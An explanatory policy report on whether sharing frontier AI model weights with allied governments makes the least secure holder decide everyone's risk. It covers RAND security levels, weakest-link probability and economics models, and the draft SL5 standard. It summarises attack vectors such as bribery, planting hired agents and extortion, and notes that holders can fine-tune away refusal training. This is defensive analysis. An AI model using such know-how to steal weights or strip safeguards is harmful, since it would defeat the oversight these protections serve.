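# Sharing frontier AI model weights among allied governments: does the least secure partner set the security of all?

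## What does it mean to share a frontier model's weights with an ally?

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Only a few companies build such models, most of them in the United States. Allied governments want to use them, sometimes for work too secret to send to a foreign company's servers. One option is to give the ally the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model.

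A holder is a company or government with a usable copy of the weights. The originating state is the one whose companies or agencies built the model and whose law governs its export. A partner is an allied government that receives the weights or access to the model. Each new holder adds a place where the weights could be stolen, and a single theft would put a copy outside the group's control. The group's protection may therefore be no better than that of its least protected member, which is called a weakest-link problem. How far an alliance faces this problem depends first on what the partner receives.

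### What a holder can do that a user cannot

A language model turns text into numbers and combines them with its weights, which are also numbers, through many layers of multiplication and addition to predict the next fragment of text. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them little by little over months of computation on thousands of specialised chips. The trained weights contain everything the model can do, and they are stored in a set of files. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, put the size of the largest models' files at terabytes. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

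Most users never handle the weights file because they rely on hosted inference, in which the provider runs the model on its own machines and users send questions and receive answers. The provider can log each request, screen questions and answers for signs of misuse, cap the volume and close an account. These controls run on the provider's machines and are not part of the weights, so anyone who holds the weights can run the model without outside monitoring.

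Some safeguards are in the weights themselves, because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A holder of the weights can undo this by training the model further on examples in which it complies. This further training, called fine-tuning, also has legitimate uses, such as adapting a model to an agency's own reports. Some hosted services offer fine-tuning too, but the provider runs it on its own machines and can inspect the examples. A holder can fine-tune the model without the provider's oversight, and can also copy the weights for a backup, a second site or a contractor.

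Running a stolen model costs far less than building one. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and frontier models have grown more expensive since. A thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

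A provider can cut off hosted access, but once it hands over a copy of the weights, it can only demand deletion and cannot confirm that every duplicate is gone. Shared weights have already leaked. RAND cited a language model from Meta, which leaked online in 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in early 2024. RAND considered only one a clear case of a leading model being permanently lost, and the other an arguable case.

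Theft can also pass unnoticed, since a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. The owner has to catch the intruder or spot the transfer. The file's size makes the transfer easier to spot, because two terabytes take about four and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second and about six months at one megabit per second. But according to RAND, most advanced persistent threats, the long-running intrusions typical of states, last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted added that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A partner could therefore mistakenly report, in good faith, that nobody had stolen its copy.

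### Five forms of sharing

In the most limited form of sharing, a partner receives only the model's answers. Its officials use the model through hosted inference, which leaves the weights where they are. They usually have structured access, a controlled interface that limits and records their use. A recipient can still reproduce some of the model's ability by training another model on its answers, a practice called distillation.

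A reserved service gives the partner more assurance. The developer or the originating state sets aside machines on its own territory for the partner, separate from those that serve the public. The partner gets guaranteed capacity and more privacy for its questions, but whoever runs the machines can still cut off its access.

With sealed hardware, the machines that run the weights are in the partner's country but are designed to stop the partner from reading or copying the weights. The chips can also provide attestation, a signed report that proves which hardware and software are in use. Whether this protection would hold against a state that has the machine in its own building is a difficult engineering question.

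With a full copy, the partner can run, retrain and duplicate the model at will. The most generous form of sharing also includes the training methods: the code, the data preparation and the engineers' working knowledge. That would let the partner build a successor, but it would also make a theft more damaging. Stolen weights lose value as newer models appear. *The classified frontier* (2026), an essay from the newsletter *Exponential View*, noted that a model anyone can now download to a laptop would have been at the frontier six months earlier. A thief who also had the methods might be able to keep up. Methods are also harder to guard, because more people need to know them and, as RAND observed of the architecture, an engineer can carry the details in memory.

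In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sketches a partnership in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would buy chips together and train a frontier model on a jointly funded cluster in the United States. American security agencies would protect the cluster. Belfield gives two options for getting the model to users. With direct access, users in every participating state would send their queries to the central project. Alternatively, the project would transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each state, which could fine-tune the model for local purposes and offer it to domestic users.

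Belfield considers direct access safer, with a lower risk of theft and misuse. But transferring the weights to licensed entities would be more efficient and allow faster responses, and participating states may want to have the weights. Belfield would allow the transfer only if information security is strong enough, and would have inspectors watch for copying and for fine-tuning that gives the model dangerous abilities. The proposal follows the example of nuclear power, in which a central plant enriches uranium and ships it to power stations while the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors the process.

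The comparison with uranium is weakest on detecting diversion, which matters most here. Inspectors can account for uranium by weight, so diverted fuel shows up as a shortfall in the records, but copying a file leaves the original in place and nothing missing. Inspectors would therefore have to prove that no one had made a copy, unless the machines themselves blocked copying. In that case, the licensed entity would become a host for sealed hardware.

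### RAND's five security levels

Governments can use RAND's scale as a common way to describe how well a copy of the weights is protected. The scale defines five classes of attacker by operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and a corresponding security level for each, SL1 to SL5. Each class of attacker has all the abilities of the class below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who they might be | Some of the measures |
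|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, standard cloud security |
| SL2 | OC2: professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professionals, capable groups on low-priority jobs | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | A narrow software interface to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
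| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on the rate of output, chips that keep weights encrypted in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The few operations that the strongest states put first | Storage on a completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret compartmented intelligence, eight independent layers |

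The wording is more cautious at the higher levels. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas at SL5 one "could plausibly" claim to stop most attackers at that level, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The levels rest largely on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

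A security level describes one system, so a developer and its partner can hold the same weights at different levels. RAND meant its scale to cover models that a separate organisation runs on its own premises, as the partner does. But most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government stealing in secret, and RAND warns that protection is much harder in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. With sealed hardware, the host government is a possible attacker and controls the building, so a level the developer has earned at home does not automatically apply to a machine abroad.

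### What governments have received so far

The best-documented transfer of closed weights (weights the developer does not publish) to a government was domestic. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* set out a plan to install one of the company's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, for researchers from three American nuclear weapons laboratories. Joshua Keating reported for Vox, in a passage quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, that an OpenAI representative arrived there in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of its o3 model. On 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that Venado was running o3 and had moved to a classified network.

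Accounts differ on whether Venado was already cut off from outside networks when the briefcases came. *Exponential View* says it was, and that OpenAI used a courier because nobody can download a model onto a disconnected system. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) dates Venado's move off those networks to August, while the laboratory wrote only that it came "earlier this year". Keating visited the laboratory, which gives the August date some weight. If that date is right, OpenAI may have sent a courier as a precaution and not because it had to.

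Either way, the case shows that a leading developer was willing to put closed weights on a government's machine, and that the physical handover is easy. It is weaker evidence about sharing between allies, because Los Alamos and OpenAI are in the same country, under the same laws and the same system of security clearances.

For allied governments, the closest example is Google's air-gapped cloud, servers that a customer runs on its own territory with no connection to the internet or to Google. In September 2025, Google announced a contract with the UK Ministry of Defence (Google Cloud, 2025), and in November it announced one for a NATO analysis and training centre that will handle classified work (Google Cloud, 2025). The Australian Department of Defence (2025) signed a standing offer for the same kind of system in December. The German armed forces are to have two physically separate installations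 in their own data centres by the end of 2027, according to Techzine's *Google to provide air-gapped Distributed Cloud to German Bundeswehr*.

None of this proves that an allied government has a closed frontier model on site. The NATO announcement promises "cutting-edge AI capabilities" without naming a model, and the British one describes a future platform that "will also enable" Google's AI tools. A contract for the servers is not evidence that Gemini, Google's main family of models, is running on them.

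An ally could hold a frontier model's weights on its own premises, because Google already sells Gemini for local use. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes Gemini as available to air-gapped customers on hardware that Google supplies, and quotes the chief executive of Samsung SDS, a South Korean technology company, on the benefits of running it locally. So at least one company from an allied country already uses the model on local machines. If a government runs Gemini on a fully disconnected system, the weights must be on that system, since no query can reach Google. In *Informationen zu VergabeBeschG, Cybersicherheit, Sovereign Cloud, AI-Mode*, a letter in the German parliament's lobby register, Google says the product has no link to any external network and can, in principle, run without updates.

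Google Cloud's standard *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* require the customer to limit who can copy or download Google's models, lock the rooms that house the storage, report breaches promptly and delete the models when the order ends. They also forbid the customer to extract the models. These clauses suggest that the customer's staff may be able to get near the files, so Google is relying partly on a promise, whatever technical barriers the hardware adds. The terms require "reasonable" security and don't refer to RAND's levels. Google may suspend a customer that breaks the rules, but suspension on a disconnected machine depends heavily on the customer's cooperation.

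Hosted inference is an everyday commercial service, and a reserved service needs no new technology. Closed models that run on a customer's premises are already sold, though it is unconfirmed whether the allied defence installations use them. Belfield's partnership, including its licensed entities, remains a proposal. Nothing in the contracts that Google and its defence customers have announced would give an ally an unrestricted copy of a model, let alone the methods to train the next one.

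## Does the least secure holder set the security of all?

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so the security of shared weights depends partly on the least secure holder. It also depends on how attackers choose their targets and how many they have the resources to attack.

### Two ways to calculate the risk

Suppose an attacker knows how well each holder protects its copy and can make one serious attempt. It will choose the least protected holder. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances that each holder would lose a copy in a given year, the group's chance of losing the weights is the largest of them. In this chosen-target model, extra security at any holder other than the least protected makes no difference.

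Now suppose that attackers try every holder, and that success at one has no bearing on success at another. The weights stay safe only if every holder keeps its copy safe, and the chance of that is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ). The chance that at least one copy leaks is therefore:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

In this independent-attacks model, every holder adds some risk. Engineers use the same multiplication, known as Lusser's law (APMdigest, *Availability Probabilities*), to calculate the reliability of a machine that stops when any part fails. In an example from ReliaWiki's *RBDs and Analytical System Reliability*, a system whose three parts are 99.5, 98.7 and 97.3 per cent reliable is 95.6 per cent reliable overall, which makes it less reliable than any of its parts.

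The table applies both models to an imaginary alliance. The percentages are illustrative, not estimates of any real holder's security.

| Holders and their yearly chances of a breach | Chosen target | Independent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Four holders at 2, 2, 3 and 5% | 5% | 11.5% |
| The same four, plus a fifth at 20% | 20% | 29.2% |
| The fifth improves to 5% | 5% | 15.9% |
| The fifth stays at 20% and the other four halve their chances | 20% | 24.7% |
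| Ten holders at 3% each | 3% | 26.3% |

In both models, money is better spent on the fifth holder. Even if attacks are independent, cutting its chance of a breach to 5 per cent lowers the group's risk far more than halving the risk at all four of the others. But this is mainly because the fifth holder has more risk to remove. Cutting its chance of a breach by one percentage point lowers the group's risk by 0.89 points, not much more than the 0.72 points from the same cut at a holder with a 2 per cent chance.

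The models' estimates differ most for the ten equal holders. Each is better protected than the worst of the original four, so the group's risk is only 3 per cent in the chosen-target model. If attackers try all ten, the risk is almost as high as in the alliance with a 20 per cent member. A minimum standard for every partner would not prevent this, because the risk comes from the number of holders.

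### Why strong members may spend too little

The chance of a breach depends partly on how much each member chooses to spend on security. Economists treat the protection of a shared asset as a public good, which benefits every member no matter who pays. The usual worry is that members will free ride, spending too little because they benefit from what others provide.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) showed that the severity of free riding depends on how members' efforts combine. The standard theory adds the efforts together. If only the largest effort counts, as when several laboratories look for the same cure, free riding is worse than that theory predicts. If only the smallest counts, free riding is considerably milder, because a member that cuts its effort reduces its own protection. The laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models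 of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer 1989) found this pattern.

Strong members of a weakest-link alliance hold back for a different reason, which is that their extra effort would be wasted. Varian models this in *System Reliability and Free Riding* with two people who maintain a computer system. Each gains v if the system works and pays c per unit of effort, and the chance that it works, P, depends on the smaller of their two efforts. Each has a preferred level of effort, at which one more unit would cost as much as it brings in (v × P′ = c, where P′ is the extra chance of success from that unit). Each will match the other's effort up to that level, but will never do more than the other.

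Many outcomes are then Nash equilibria, meaning that neither person gains by changing course alone. They range from no effort to the lower of the two people's preferred levels. Of these outcomes, the highest level is best for both people, but it provides only as much security as the person with the lower ratio of benefit to cost would choose.

A simple formula illustrates the size of the effect. Let the chance of a breach be e⁻ˣ, where x is the smaller of two governments' security efforts, so that each extra unit cuts the chance by the same proportion. Each government's preferred breach chance is then c/v, where c is its cost per unit of effort and v is the value it places on the weights. Suppose both value the weights equally, and a unit of effort costs the strong government 2 per cent of that value and the weak one 20 per cent. The strong government alone would choose a 2 per cent breach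 chance, but together they end up at 20 per cent. The best breach chance for the two jointly is (c₁ + c₂)/(v₁ + v₂), or 11 per cent. The strong government would willingly do more, but it cannot lower the group's risk by spending more at home.

Varian also finds that larger groups do worse when costs differ, because they are more likely to include a member for whom security is very expensive. If all members are identical, adding more changes nothing. This result depends on the weakest-link rule and fails when attackers try every holder, as the ten equal holders in the table show.

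If attacks on members are independent, a strong member's security spending helps only if nobody else leaks the weights. Alongside one partner with a 20 per cent chance of being breached, each unit of security is worth 80 per cent of what it would be worth to a sole holder. With four such partners the figure is 41 per cent, and with ten it is 11 per cent. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), whose *Interdependent Security* began with the case of airline security, found that the incentive to invest can approach zero as the number of unprotected members grows. In a small alliance with one weak partner, though, the incentive falls only modestly.

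Kunreuther and Heal also found that identical members often face two stable outcomes: either everyone invests or nobody does. For example, two governments might each value the secrecy of the weights at 100 and be able to pay 16 to cut their own breach chance from 20 to 2 per cent. The investment is worth 17.6 to a government if the other has already paid but only 14.4 if it hasn't, so it makes sense only in the first case. Neither government therefore has a reason to pay first, even though both would be better off if both paid.

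One committed member can break the deadlock. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) extended the analysis to members that differ from one another and face a loss that can happen only once, much like a model leak. They worked out when investment by some members leads the rest to invest too. In the two-government example, a promise by one to invest regardless of what the other does would be enough to get the other to invest.

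Fear of being blamed for a leak may also push members to do more to protect the weights. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) analyses a "weakest-target" game, in which the attacker compromises the least protected member and leaves the rest unharmed. Members try to stay just above the lowest level of protection, and in almost every version of the game they spend more than is best for the group. Stolen weights differ from this game because they harm every member, but the embarrassment, and perhaps the loss of future models, would fall on the holder that leaked.

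That pressure is weak if the holder has little to lose. *Weakest Target Security Games with Heterogeneous Agents* (2011) found that one such member can distort everyone's incentives and produce very ineffective defences. A partner could easily be in this position if it did not pay to build the model and has no AI company that would lose sales after a theft.

### When it pays to secure a partner

A strong member that cannot lower the group's risk by spending at home may be able to do so by spending abroad. Vicary and Sandler (2002), in *Weakest-link public goods*, compared two ways to help a weaker country: giving it money and contributing directly (in kind) to its protection. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, built a model with the same two stages: countries first decide what to give each other, then divide what they have between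 their own consumption and the public good. The smaller total contribution sets the level of the public good for both countries.

In this model, a purely selfish rich country will give money to a poor one if the gap in wealth is wide enough. Let α be the largest share of its wealth that a country would willingly put into the public good. The rich country gains by giving when the poor one has less than α/(1 + α) of their combined wealth, which is a third if α is a half and one eleventh if α is a tenth. Lei and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Vicary, which concluded that such transfers can "involve no altruism on the part of donors".

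The wealth condition fits model weights less well than it fits epidemics. An allied government can probably afford to guard a few machines, and is more likely to lack specialists or have other priorities than to lack money. Varian likewise treats income as less important in computer security than the costs and benefits of effort. The general result still applies, because a donor can gain from lowering a partner's costs even when the partner is rich.

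According to Lei and colleagues, Vicary and Sandler found that giving money can leave both donor and recipient better off when they are equally good at producing protection. In-kind help therefore makes more sense if the donor is better at it, as a developer that already guards the same model may well be. In-kind help is also harder to divert, since a partner can spend a grant on something else more easily than it can repurpose a locked server room.

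Lei and colleagues compared in-kind help with money in an experiment on 140 students in New Zealand, who played in pairs for 30 rounds. When the rich player started each round with 8.25 units and the poor one with 1.75, in-kind help produced more of the public good. When the split was 6.25 to 3.75, money produced more. Rich players preferred to help in kind in both cases, even when it wasn't in their interest. Students dividing small sums are weak evidence about governments, but the result suggests that donors may choose in-kind help because they like the control.

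How much a donor should pay depends on the damage a theft would do. Cutting the fifth holder's breach chance in the table from 20 to 5 per cent lowers the group's yearly risk by 13.3 percentage points. If a theft would cost the other four members $1 billion, the reduction is worth $133 million a year to them. Halving their own breach chances lowers the group's risk by 4.5 points, which is worth $45 million a year.

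The originating state can also leave the fifth partner out, a choice that countries in an epidemic do not have about their neighbours. Excluding the partner lowers the yearly risk to 11.5 per cent, compared with 15.9 per cent if it is included and its security is subsidised. Paying for the partner's security is therefore rational only if having the partner hold the weights is worth more to the donor than the subsidy plus the extra 4.4 percentage points of risk. This is unlikely if hosted inference would serve the partner nearly as well.

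Helping less secure partners does not always work. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods*, found that lowering even one member's costs benefits everyone, but that transferring technology can be futile. A partner that expects help may also postpone its own spending. But *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* found that agreements between unequal members fail without transfers, so a treaty that only asks every partner to do its best is unlikely to be enough.

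Varian's alternative to payment is a standard of due care. If the system fails, a member that fell short of the standard must cover the others' losses, while a member that met it owes nothing. Varian shows that this rule can produce the best joint level of effort in the weakest-link case, whereas making members pay regardless of the care they took generally does not. A court would struggle to collect such damages from a government, but an originating state could withhold the next model from a partner that fails an inspection. This penalty works before a theft, when careless partners can still be identified, whereas afterward the members may never learn whose copy leaked.

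### How attackers and defenders change the result

The claim that the least secure holder sets the security of all is strictly true if an attacker can tell which holder is weakest, can make only one serious attempt and needs only one copy. One copy is enough for ordinary weights files, unless the developer has split the model across sites so that a thief needs every part. Attackers differ in whether they can identify the weakest holder and in how many serious attempts they can make.

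An attacker who did not know how well the five holders in the table protect their copies would have to pick one at random, and would succeed 6.4 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent. Keeping the list of holders and their defences secret therefore has some value, though a capable intelligence service will try to discover them.

As the number of attempts increases, the result moves from the chosen-target model towards the independent-attacks model. With two attempts, an attacker would try the holders at 20 and 5 per cent and have a 24 per cent chance of at least one success. A third attempt raises this to 26.3 per cent, and trying all five holders raises it to 29.2 per cent. The first attempt accounts for most of this risk, so the weakest-link claim is a good approximation for an alliance with one conspicuously insecure member. It is a poor approximation for the ten equal holders, where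 the chance of at least one success rises from 3 per cent with one attempt to 26.3 per cent with ten.

AI is making some attacks cheaper. According to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, the freely downloadable Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000. Breaking into a browser is only one step towards stealing weights from a well-guarded network. But if the other steps also become cheaper, fewer attackers will have to choose between targets, and the number of holders will matter more.

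Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, studied an extreme form of this contest, in which a defender must hold every front and an attacker needs to win only one. With enough fronts, the defender can expect to gain nothing, even with an advantage at each one, and will sometimes give up without a fight. An alliance of five has far fewer fronts than that, but the result suggests that good security at each site may not be enough to protect a large number of sites.

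Attackers also respond to improvements. If the fifth holder cuts its breach chance to 5 per cent, attackers will shift some of their effort to the other holders, whose breach chances will rise. The fall from 29.2 to 15.9 per cent in the table therefore probably overstates the benefit of the improvement.

#### Shared flaws

In the independent-attacks model, breaches are unrelated, but allies often buy the same chips, cloud software and network equipment. If each holder's chance of a breach stays the same, overlap between breaches brings the group's risk closer to that of its weakest member. For the five holders, the risk would be 20 per cent if the others leaked only when the weakest did. If no two ever leaked in the same year, it would be the sum of the five chances, 32 per cent.

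This does not make shared equipment safer, since a common flaw may raise every holder's chance of a breach. Suppose the original four holders also face a 3 per cent chance of a flaw that exposes them all. Their combined risk rises from 11.5 to 14.2 per cent, and helping the weakest partner does not remove the increase. But the developer would face the same flaw even if it shared with nobody, so sharing adds only the risks particular to each new holder, such as those from its staff, buildings and own mistakes.

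#### Detection

A holder that notices an intruder before the transfer finishes can still prevent the theft. If the fifth holder stopped half of the breaches that would otherwise have succeeded, its chance of theft would fall from 20 to 10 per cent and the group's from 29.2 to 20.3 per cent. Detecting a theft afterwards cannot recover the copy, but it can prevent the next theft. If a partner receives every new model and cannot detect theft, an intruder could copy each one as it arrives.

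#### A partner more secure than the developer

The least secure holder may be the company that built the model. Suppose the developer has a 10 per cent chance of a breach and a partner's defence ministry has a 2 per cent chance. If the ministry also gets a copy, the overall risk stays at 10 per cent in the chosen-target model and rises to 11.8 per cent with independent attacks. In both cases, security spending should go first to the developer. Giving a copy to a more secure partner doesn't make the group safer, because the developer still has its own. The partner could make the group safer only by sharing its expertise or by storing the weights in the developer's place.

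### How fast a stolen model loses its value

The calculations so far treat every theft as equally harmful, but stolen weights lose value with age. The developer builds better models, while the thief can improve the stolen copy only by training it further. Eventually someone publishes an open-weight model with the same abilities, which anyone can download. From then on, the theft gives the thief no advantage in ability over anyone else.

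In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, using an index that combines many tests. The gap was about as large as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had estimated a lag of about three months in October 2025, so the lag was not steadily shrinking.

The lag is longer for hacking, which matters more to security agencies. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

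Ageing considerably reduces the risk from any one model. If the chance of a leak from any of the five holders is 29.2 per cent in a year, it is 10.9 per cent in four months and 15.9 per cent in six. If the model's advantage also declines steadily to nothing over that time, a theft at a random moment captures, on average, half of the original advantage.

An originating state could send partners each model several months late, when a leak would reveal little that the public could not already download. But partners would then gain little over using an open-weight model, except perhaps confidence in who built it.

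But partners that want the current model will expect each new release, so there will always be a fresh copy to steal. The yearly chance of a leak remains 29.2 per cent, and ageing reduces only the damage from each leak. Ageing may also fail to deter attackers. In Varian's model of a single attacker and defender, the attacker gives up when its ratio of cost to benefit is higher than the defender's. An AI model that soon becomes obsolete is worth less to steal but also less to guard, and if both values fall by the same proportion, the outcome does not change.

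Some of the damage from a theft can outlast the model's lead over other models. A thief that uses a superior hacking model for four months may gain access to networks that it keeps for years, and it can train its own models on the stolen model's answers. If an agency fine-tuned the stolen copy on secret reports, the thief may also learn some of what was in them. The release of an equally capable open-weight model wouldn't make that information harmless, so a partner's fine-tuned copy could need protection long after the original model has become ordinary.

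## How secure are the weights before any ally receives them?

A new partner becomes the weakest link only if it is less secure than those who already hold the weights, so the effect of sharing depends on how well the developer already protects them. Most of the public evidence is expert judgement, starting with RAND's 2024 study.

### How RAND assessed the attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts: 14 from frontier AI companies, including eight who worked in security, six national security officials, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. With their help, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at a model's weights. These range from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery, tampering with equipment and a military takeover of the site. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of a real attack, if most of the experts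 who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts knew of attacks that had never become public. Some vectors are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

One of the 38 vectors is extra, less secure copies of sensitive data. RAND pointed out that a thief can steal the weights from such a copy even if security is comprehensive everywhere else. A single organisation can therefore have its own weakest link. This also applies to types of defence, since excellent software security does not stop a bribed engineer.

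The experts scored each vector for each class of attacker, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). Each score represents the chance that one operation would succeed against one target. The table converts the scores for attacks through people into percentages.

| Method | OC1 and OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery or willing cooperation | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
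| Extortion | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Leverage over the organisation | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Access that the organisation approved | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | over 80% |

These figures are for an average technology company with only SL1 protection, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when other steps remain. The figures therefore don't measure the chance of losing the weights. They are also rough averages of opinions that differed widely on attacks through people, buildings and suppliers.

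RAND considered eight attack vectors, including getting an agent hired, probably out of reach for criminals but feasible for states. A company that has kept criminals out for years therefore has little evidence of how it would fare against an intelligence service.

### What the higher levels require

RAND assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level (SL) at which the attackers would make it necessary, and costs rise steeply from SL3 upwards. At SL3, the security team has at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the company's staff, whichever is larger. At SL4, it has about 100 people, at least ten of whom have first-hand experience of highly capable state attackers.

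The hardware limits on output at SL4 can be as simple as deliberately slow cables. RAND suggested capping yearly output at around 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a two-terabyte model that is 100 gigabytes, so a thief who used the entire allowance would need 20 years to copy the file. The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would severely hamper legitimate users without stopping theft.

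SL4 also includes a rule that third parties never get access to the weights or the place where they are kept. A partner government is a third party, so a developer that strictly followed the rule could not give it a copy. The originating state would have to make an exception, and the obvious condition is that the partner meets SL4 itself.

SL5 adds armed guards and a ban on anyone working with the system alone. RAND (2024) concluded that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and deploy, which would mean about 2029. RAND was unsure whether the work would happen unless someone pressed for it, and expected SL5 to require help from national security agencies.

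### How far the developers have come

RAND also listed urgent steps that leading developers had not fully taken in 2024, most of which they could complete in about a year. They included keeping every copy of the weights on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much further behind. Researchers still sometimes kept weights on their laptops, which even RAND's SL2 benchmark rules out.

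Thiergart stressed that this was a personal estimate and that the companies had not published their levels. The estimate is informed, because Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with the companies' security staff. But it dates from May 2025, and developers may have improved their security since.

Anthropic and OpenAI each published a policy in 2023 that tied safety measures to what their models could do, but RAND found in 2024 that policies of this kind did not yet contain concrete security plans. Nevo was just as critical of later versions in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework planned only SL2 for a model that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework did not commit the company to any specific security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism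 significantly more likely.

Companies revise these documents, so Nevo's criticism may not apply to the current ones. A company can also be more secure than it has promised to be, and Thiergart's estimate suggests that most were already at least close to SL2. But a commitment is more useful to an originating state than an estimate, because the state can hold the company to it.

Nevo gives two reasons why developers spend too little on security. First, they bear only part of the harm from a breach. For example, if a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. Second, a developer that spends heavily on security may lose ground to rivals that don't. Both reasons apply before any ally is involved, and they are why a government might protect the weights more carefully than the company that made them.

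### The 2026 standard for SL5

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of what SL5 would require in practice. It aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, close to RAND's five-year figure. A developer that had prepared could then switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft mainly covers measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation.

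Under the draft, the weights stay in an enclave, a group of machines in a single building that run only approved and digitally signed code. The enclave sits inside a larger research network that has no connection to the outside world. A physical limit on the enclave's outgoing data is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if every other defence fails. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. The buildings follow American government rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence, with interlocking doors, shielding against stray radio signals and almost no windows. At least two fully vetted people must be present at all times.

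Several parts of this design do not exist yet. Commercial AI chips lack some of the necessary protections, and their makers do not claim that the chips can stop an attacker with physical access. Nobody can reliably detect malicious content in the outside data that a developer feeds to its models. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether a long-distance connection can be secured against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row. An alliance would face this last problem immediately because it would have to send each new model to partners abroad. Couriers could carry the models on encrypted drives, but every delivery would be another chance for theft.

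The draft also relies on vetting staff, whom it sorts into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Thiergart and colleagues describe this as the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance, but say that companies may need government help to vet people adequately against the attacker assumed in the draft.

Other recent work agrees that developers cannot reach this level alone. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, and concluded that AI companies face threats from states that no single company can handle. The experts' top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, rather than a technical defence. Better ways to audit AI companies ranked seventh, which suggests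 that outsiders still lack a dependable way to check a developer's security.

Some of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclosed that it could profit from several of the recommendations. This is a reason to be cautious about the call for more audits, but less so about deterrence, which only governments can provide. The sources are also not fully independent of each other, since Nevo co-wrote both the RAND study and *AI Security Priorities*, and the task force adopted RAND's levels. However, the task force's contributors include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, who know their own companies' defences and have no obvious reason to exaggerate the weaknesses.

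### Why know-how is harder to contain than a file

Besides the weights, a developer has to protect the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale to cover them. Between 2012 and 2023, improvements in method halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

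A developer can put a weights file on a few guarded servers, but an insight may be spread across code, documents, chat messages and engineers' memories. Some of the most important insights are also the simplest, and limits on network traffic would not stop them from leaking by word of mouth. Participants in the study's workshop said that an idea as influential as the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

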